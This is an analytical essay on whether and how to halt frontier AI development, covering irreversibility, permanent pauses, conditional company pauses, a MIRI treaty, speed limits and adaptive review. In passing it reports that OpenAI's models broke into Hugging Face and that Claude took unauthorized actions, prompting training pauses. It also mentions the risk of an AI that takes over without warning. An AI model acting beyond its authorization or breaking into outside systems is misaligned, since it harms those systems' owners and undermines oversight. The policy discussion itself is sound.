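People could outlive a dictatorship or rebuild after a war, but nobody would be left after extinction. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues for special precautions against worst cases when a catastrophe is possible. If preventing extinction took absolute priority, a government would halt AI development if that made extinction any less likely, without needing to know how likely a dictatorship was.

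Even giving absolute priority to preventing extinction requires a judgment about probability, because a halt that collapsed into a race could also end in extinction. Such a rule is also hard to accept, because it would require a government to start a war that was certain to kill a billion people if doing so lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion.

Without absolute priority, someone has to decide how much worse extinction is than a lasting dictatorship and estimate how a halt would change the chance of each, which means applying the net-risk test again.

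Some people deny that a survivable outcome is always much better. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, calls never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk because "if no one builds it, everyone dies." Everyone now alive would eventually die whether humanity went extinct or never built superintelligence, but only extinction would also prevent later generations. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who count only those alive today, or who think a future without superintelligence would be worth little.

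For everyone else, the severity of extinction is a reason to favor whichever halt makes it least likely, whether that is a short halt that gives researchers time or a permanent one.

### Can people undo the choice?

Unlike extinction, a halt is reversible, because a government can lift it. Economists say that a choice has option value if it keeps other choices open. Sunstein (2006) argues that when regulators face an irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

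Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI brings a gain of 10 units if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. A one-year halt causes a loss of 2 units either way. If people learn during that year which kind of AI they would be building, they can go ahead only if it is safe. The halt then leaves them 98 units better off if AI is dangerous and 2 units worse off if it is safe, so halting is better on average if the chance of danger is above 2 percent. The table shows what happens when the halt works less well.

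| What people learn, and whether the halt ends | Chance of danger above which the halt is worth its price |
|---|---|
| They always learn whether AI is safe | 2 percent |
| They learn half the time, and otherwise go ahead without knowing | 4 percent |
| They always learn, but there is a one-in-five chance that the halt never ends | About 4 percent |
| The same, but safe AI brings a gain of 100 units instead of 10 | About 18 percent |
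| They learn nothing and go ahead anyway | None |

To use this argument for a halt, a government needs at least rough probabilities that AI is dangerous, that it would learn something useful during the halt, and that development could resume afterwards. It may also find a less drastic option than a halt. Carlsmith thinks the case is especially strong for what he calls "building the brakes", which is much like MIRI's off switch.

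Irreversibility is hard to define, however. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes losing flexibility from losing something distinctive and irreplaceable. He has also pointed out that there can be irreversible harms on both sides of a decision. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, but a society that spends heavily on avoiding them can't get the money back if the danger turns out to be small.

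A halt can also cause irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a cure. Supporters of a halt can answer that humanity could still change course after those deaths, but not after extinction. That answer is strong if governments could actually end the halt.

### Would a halt become permanent?

Katja Grace, who has studied AI risk for many years, thinks people would resume AI development after a halt. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she rates the risk of a stop lasting an extremely long time as low. She compares those who fear it to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters believe. She suspects that some of her opponents trust present society so much more than future society that they would make enormous sacrifices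 to have present society make the decision.

Twenty days after her post of November 10, 2026, wolajacy gave an economic reason to expect the opposite. On this account, AI progress has only two basic drivers, cheaper computing and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment, so it would be hard to revive once it had stopped. A pause would therefore probably bring on an "AI winter", a period of scarce funding, leaving only cheaper computing to drive progress.

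Even if that is right, it is an argument about a long delay. If the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, it would be about a thousand times greater after 25 years, and a new generation of investors could start from there. AI research has recovered from earlier winters, in the 1970s and the late 1980s. But a recovery after 25 years would come too late for many people alive today.

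Grace's reply is about forgetting, but a halt could also last because officials kept postponing its end. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks each time at the cold water. Even officials who didn't balk might delay forever if the people in charge were always healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades. After those decades, their successors would have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

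The risk that a halt becomes permanent therefore depends on who halts. A leading company's pause ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long, especially if a political movement against AI brought it about and made the idea of superintelligence shameful. He thinks a tightly enforced global ban carries the greatest risk, because development would continue nowhere.

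Some supporters of a halt want it to last. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally last decades, during which people might "fortify" it so that it could continue indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban but clearly don't want it to last forever. They say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

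Past halts have had different outcomes. The US government resumed funding for dangerous virus research after three years. Japan has restarted some of its reactors since Fukushima, but Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Many countries banned human cloning decades ago, and it is unclear whether they will ever allow it. Cloning never promised profits or military power on the scale of AI, which supports Grace. But preventing cloning doesn't require a powerful international inspectorate, and an inspectorate with such power over AI might be reluctant to give it up.

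Some halts would be easier to reverse than others. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers Alexander by proposing that a single company stop training but resume if others don't follow. The company would move its researchers to alignment and product work, so it could restart without rebuilding its team, and its products would keep earning money. But it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals would follow, and Irving admits that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

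Reversibility is therefore a good argument for a short halt, especially one that ends automatically. The argument gets weaker as the halt gets longer and its enforcement stronger, and it may even count against an indefinite global halt.

### Which option teaches people in time?

For most hazards, Wiener wants regulators to learn as they go. They can monitor results, study near misses, license new products in stages and review their rules every five or ten years. He makes an exception for disasters that could end civilization. That exception seems to favor a halt, since a government could review one after a year and lift it if the side effects were worse than expected.

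The best objection is that a halt cuts off the most useful evidence. If safety research goes fastest once developers can study the dangerous system itself, as Bostrom assumes, they should stop late. Alexander describes a similar plan for a world without a global pause. Companies that take alignment seriously would keep up with their competitors, stop just before superintelligence, and spend whatever lead they had on alignment research, which their nearly superintelligent AI could help with. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

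The plan works only if the companies recognize the brink when they reach it. Suppose continued development carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and 70 percent of the catastrophes would give a clear warning in time. Even a government that responded perfectly to every warning would face a 6 percent risk. Irving's doubt that the main disputes will end in time suggests the share without a warning could be large. Nobody has measured that share, so this comparison too depends on an unknown probability.

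Bostrom warns that if a halt came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Supporters of an early pause reply that nobody can time a halt to the exact moment it becomes necessary, and that having paused once would make it easier to pause again. Both reactions are plausible, because a public that saw no disaster could conclude either that the pause had worked or that it had been unnecessary.

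Someone who expects clear warnings has reason to prefer a short halt late in development, and someone who doesn't has reason to prefer an immediate one. The need to learn is a weak reason for an indefinite halt, because researchers would eventually run short of new things to discover about old models. But that could take a long time if Barnett and Scher are right that the necessary research might take decades.

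### Can other measures reduce the dangers?

A danger is a weaker objection to an option if people can reduce the danger without rejecting the option. If AI development continues, developers can test their models more thoroughly and spend more on safety research. If it halts, governments can restrict chip exports to countries that carry on, exempt medical AI from the halt and divide the power to enforce it among several bodies.

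Carlsmith lists three things that could keep AI development safe: progress in safety research, accurate evaluation of the risks, and restraint in making AI more capable. He argues that sometimes only restraint will work. If making the next generation of AI safe takes longer than developers have, better tests will reveal the problem but won't give them more time. He says that people who find that situation realistic and still reject restraint are in effect planning to die if it arises.

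His opponents can reply that some dangers of a halt, such as a dictatorship that has already become unshakable, have no separate remedy either. Remedies can also work against each other. Stricter inspections make secret AI projects less likely, but they give the inspectors more power to abuse.

For a short halt, the partial remedies look fairly good, because export controls need to hold back rivals for only a few months and companies can keep their researchers. They look worse for a long halt, because better algorithms let smaller projects do dangerous work with fewer chips. But judging a remedy requires estimating how much it lowers the chance of harm.

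A few measures are worth taking whatever the odds. Better protection against the theft of model weights, for example, would be useful with or without a halt, so the case for it doesn't help a government decide whether to halt development.

### Unknown does not mean equal

Sunstein's argument does defeat the rule that an option is intolerable if it carries an unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, because every option would fail that test. It is therefore not enough for supporters of a halt to say that nobody can rule out extinction, or for opponents to say the same of a permanent dictatorship.

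Not knowing how dangerous it would be to halt AI development or to continue it doesn't make the two risks equal. A doctor may be unable to give the odds of survival for either of two patients and still be sure that one is sicker. Inferring that the risks are equal requires assuming that unknown chances are equal, and that assumption gives different answers depending on how people divide up the possible outcomes.

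Even a real tie would not be a reason to continue. Governments often settle such cases by deciding who bears the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread Declaration, developers would lose a tie because they have to show that their activity is safe. Under American law, the regulator often loses, as the Environmental Protection Agency did when a court threw out most of its asbestos ban. Someone who argues that development should continue because nobody knows which risk is greater has already placed the burden of proof on those who want to stop it.

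## Designing a halt that creates fewer risks

A government can try to make a halt in AI development less dangerous even if it can't tell whether halting is more dangerous than continuing. This is the third step in Graham and Wiener's procedure, the search for an option that lowers several risks together.

### The risk protection frontier

Wiener explains the step with a graph. One axis shows how well a society protects people from the target risk, and the other shows how well it protects them from the countervailing risk. The risk protection frontier is the curve of the best combinations the society can achieve with its resources and knowledge. Graham and Wiener adapted it from the curve economists draw to show which combinations of goods an economy can produce.

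Weakening passenger airbags moves a society along the frontier, because fewer children die but the bags save fewer adults. An airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat shifts the frontier outward by protecting both groups better. A society inside the frontier can improve both kinds of protection without inventing anything, for example by moving children to the back seat, which took only a rule.

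A regulator who moves along the frontier has to weigh adults' lives against children's, but a risk-superior move requires neither that weighing nor an estimate of probabilities. In the invented example with a break-even probability of 10 percent, the halt removed half of the target risk, offsets brought back a fifth of the original risk, and other dangers added 3 percentage points. Suppose a redesign cuts the offsets to a tenth of the original risk and the other dangers to 2 points. The new design then has a lower total risk than the old one, whatever the chance of catastrophe from continued development. The difference is 1.1 points if that chance is 1 percent and 6 points if it is 50 percent.

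However, that only compares one halt with another. The redesign lowers the break-even probability to 5 percent, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent would still prefer to continue. We could call a halt better than continued development without weighing risks only if it made none of the listed dangers worse, and a halt that delayed a single cure would fail that test. An analyst also has to know the direction of each effect. This is easier than knowing its size, but the long dispute over lighter cars shows that experts can get even the direction wrong.

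AI development also continues while people search for a better design. Grace thinks people around her worry too much about getting AI regulation exactly right. She argues that badly written rules will mostly slow AI by accident, and that this matters very little compared with failing to stop dangerous AI. She may be right about ordinary regulation, but a badly designed halt could also let a less careful developer take the lead or start a war, so its design deserves more care.

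### A company that stops on condition

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for the view that companies, employees and countries that take the danger of AI seriously should stop at once, even if they expect others to carry on. Alexander opposes it. As Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander considers a global pause the best outcome but doubts that it will happen. He thinks that without one, much of humanity's chance of survival depends on careful companies leading AI development, which they can't do if they have already stopped.

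Irving answers that Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too, but resumes if nobody follows. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, so it can start without waiting for a common definition. Later it adapts the definition with other companies and governments.

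The right to resume reduces displacement and makes a permanent stop unlikely. *Against SURA* and an older post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, warn that staff who dislike the pause may leave and speed up a competitor. Moving researchers to alignment and product work also helps reduce this risk. The older post recommends keeping capability researchers happy while they wait.

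Under Irving's design, rivals who continue during the pause still pose a danger, and the company still falls somewhat behind them. Outsiders also can't easily check a pause that a company has defined for itself. Product work might even make models more capable, since a better coding assistant also helps build the next model.

A conditional pause may draw less public attention than an unconditional one. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit AI companies and raise the alarm clearly do some good. A company that announces it may be back in three months raises a weaker alarm. If so, Irving's condition gives up some public attention in return for less displacement, which makes it a tradeoff rather than a clear improvement.

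Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Alexander's fallback would make careful companies race to build dangerous AI in order to gain time for safety work. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The second option would reduce displacement within that group but not by anyone outside it.

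*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would give developers a shared trigger for pausing, so they would not have to guess what rivals will do. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They resume only after meeting safety thresholds. This reduces the risk that paused work shifts to another member, but in the voluntary version only public pressure holds members to the agreement. The scheme also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

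In the summer of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it trains and tests models. These pauses show that a company can stop briefly to make repairs, but they don't test Irving's idea, because neither company was trying to draw its rivals into a longer pause.

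### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause, negotiate with China, and resume slowly if the talks fail. A national pause binds all American developers at once, so none of them falls behind another by pausing. The plan to resume also reduces the danger that an authoritarian country takes the lead.

This design doesn't remove the overhang, because chips and ideas still build up during the talks. It also gives China a reason to stall, since it could catch up while the talks continue. The United States could announce a deadline, but then Chinese negotiators would know how long to stall, and American companies would know when to have their chips ready. It could instead resume development once Chinese models came within, say, three months of American ones. That would avoid a known date but require good intelligence about models China hasn't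 released.

Tighter export controls might ease this problem by making China take longer to catch up. Amodei also wants to combine export controls with negotiation, and he has welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If American developers spent the pause on safety research, as in Gan's policy, they would benefit even if the talks failed.

### A treaty with inspections

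*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at MIRI, proposes a halt led by the United States and China. The researchers want it to cover every country because an American halt alone might gain only about six months, and a halt that bound only the United States and China perhaps a couple of years.

The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above a hundredth of that. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Existing models would remain available.

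Countries would also have to stop research on better algorithms. The researchers cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do work that takes almost 3,900 today, and inspectors would have to search for very small projects. To check that the research had stopped, governments would interview people in the field and encourage whistleblowers. The researchers think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

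These rules reduce displacement more than any national halt could. But a country could still break the agreement openly and restart quickly, because it would still have its chips. The researchers considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this to preserve the safe uses of today's AI.

The agreement also adds dangers, most of which its proposers acknowledge. Inspections could leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. A council initially made up of only the United States and China would govern the whole system, including the tracking of chips and AI researchers. The proposers answer that without a halt, superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a serious reply, but governments would still have to weigh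 one concentration of power against another, so it doesn't make the agreement risk-superior to continuing.

An earlier halt could lower both the risk of catastrophe and the enforcers' power. Once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments have to control how people run it as well as how companies train its successors, and that requires more intrusive inspections. But halting earlier would also make people wait longer for any benefits of later models.

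The researchers propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. This suits governments that aren't yet willing to halt. But development continues during the early stages, and chips spread to more places that inspectors would later have to find.

### Speed limits

In November, Amodei proposed a slowdown, which he wants Congress to support with legislation. He lists five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit, and pacing the frontier. The government could also block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

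The speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait. Customers could still use the new model, so a medical researcher might lose little or nothing. The rule would also create less overhang than a halt, because training would continue.

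Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland assumes that the government imposes the rule in January 2027 and applies it to every small improvement. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout.

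A speed limit would allow more time between dangerous advances without preventing any of them. If the rule applied only to "significantly" better models, as Amodei suggests, companies would have a reason to split one large improvement into many small ones. A purely American rule would also use up part of the country's lead over China, and at five months perhaps most of it.

Developers might also shape the rules to suit themselves. Ramos (2026), in *What Dario Amodei’s recent call for a pause on AI gets wrong*, supports stronger governance but warns against giving developers too much influence. A weak federal law could reduce protection if it overrode stricter state laws. Amodei wants to avoid this by leaving states free to go further in most areas and keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees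 on both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

### Building the brakes first

Carlsmith thinks governments should acquire the ability to halt AI development before they decide whether to use it. Frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments can control. Anthropic made a similar request in June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It wanted developers to have a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, and warned that slowing down alone could backfire.

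Most dangers of a halt don't arise until someone orders one, so building the ability to halt AI development doesn't delay cures or create a burst of pent-up progress after a halt. That ability also doesn't reduce the risk a halt is meant to address until someone uses it. But it immediately adds some of the danger of concentrated power, because a government that can see and stop every large training run might use that ability against a political opponent or a foreign competitor.

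Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which allows the next step once developers have shown that it is safe. Red-lighting is easier to set up, because inspectors don't need to understand a company's methods to see that it has stopped. But if algorithms kept improving in secret, a red light might not last long. Governments would then need a way to approve safe projects, and might have to design it in a hurry.

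### How a halt ends

The conditions for ending a halt affect how dangerous it is from the start. PauseAI proposes a pause with no fixed length, which would end only when there was broad technical and democratic agreement that people knew how to build frontier AI safely. It would cover models with more than a trillion parameters, training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and models likely to be more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The last condition would now cover every frontier model.

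Ending a halt only when set conditions are met reduces the danger of an unprepared restart and gives developers no date to prepare for, but it makes a permanent halt more likely. MIRI's researchers suggest specific conditions, including an alignment field with a long record of solving problems and good controls on misuse. These would be easier to check than vaguer ones but could still take decades to meet.

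A fixed end date limits how long the halt can last, but companies could stockpile chips and plan their largest training runs for the day the halt ends. Progress would then probably catch up partly with the old trend, so powerful AI would arrive later but people would have less time for the most critical stage, as a comment in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* described in an earlier round of the debate.

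Governments could avoid a sudden restart by raising the limit in steps. If they allowed training runs of 10²⁴ operations on the first day and doubled the limit every three months, companies would have to wait a year to use 10²⁵. The stockpile would be less useful, but inspectors would have to stay for that extra year.

The table lists features that lower one danger while raising another, with changes that might ease the tradeoff. The entries are judgments.

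| Feature | Danger it lowers | Danger it raises | Change that might help with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections of chips and data centers | Secret projects overtake those who stopped | Abuse of power by the inspectors; leaked secrets | Tamper-resistant chips that reveal how people use them, so that fewer inspectors need access |
| Fixed end date | The halt becomes permanent | Stockpiling and a sudden restart | A limit on training that rises in steps |
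| Proof of safety before resuming | An unprepared restart | The halt becomes permanent | Specific tests, agreed in advance and reviewed regularly |
| Right to resume if rivals continue | Rivals take the lead | A return to racing | A trigger that stops all developers together |
| Exemption for safety research | Lost safety learning | Capability work under another name | Publishing results so that no company gains an advantage |
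| Keeping existing chips in use | Loss of today's protective uses | A quick restart if the halt collapses | None without closer monitoring |

The chips in the first row could let governments learn what they need to know while seeing less of everything else. MIRI's researchers expect inspectors to need physical access at first, since the technology isn't ready.

### Rules that adjust

A government can't foresee every effect of a halt, but it can plan for corrections when it writes the rule. Under this approach, called planned adaptive regulation, it decides in advance what to monitor, when to review the rule and, sometimes, which results will change the rule automatically.

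Governments might review a halt every six months. Between reviews, they could count the chips outside monitored sites, measure the efficiency of new algorithms and track how close developers outside the halt were to the frontier. They could tighten controls on chips if they discovered a secret data center, or allow larger training runs if alignment methods repeatedly succeeded. Wiener wants such reviews to cover unintended harms as well, so evidence that the halt was delaying medicines could lead governments to widen the exemption for medical AI.

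*AI breakout time* proposes setting the capability limit according to how long a skilled team that broke the rules would need to reach dangerous AI. This limit could tighten as algorithms improved, whereas one fixed at today's frontier would gradually give less warning.

Wiener thinks adaptive rules work best when conditions are changing fast or when regulators are likely to learn something important. But these rules cost money to monitor and create uncertainty for businesses that invest based on the current rules. Under a halt, that uncertainty could be dangerous as well as expensive, because a company that thought the next review might lift the halt would have a reason to keep chips and researchers ready.

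Wiener's exception for existential disasters is also a problem for adaptive rules, because such disasters are too rare and too destructive to learn from. He adds that their size makes them hard to care about, since people feel more for an identifiable victim than for humanity as a whole. Reviewers of the halt could hear from a patient waiting for a drug but not from victims of an extinction that hadn't happened, so repeated reviews might weaken a halt that was working.

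Regulators could partly correct for this by treating near misses as evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic did something like this when they paused some training after their agents got into other organizations' systems. But an AI that could take over might give no such warning, so governments would have to choose the triggers for that danger before they had seen the harm, relying on the same disputed forecasts as the decision to halt.
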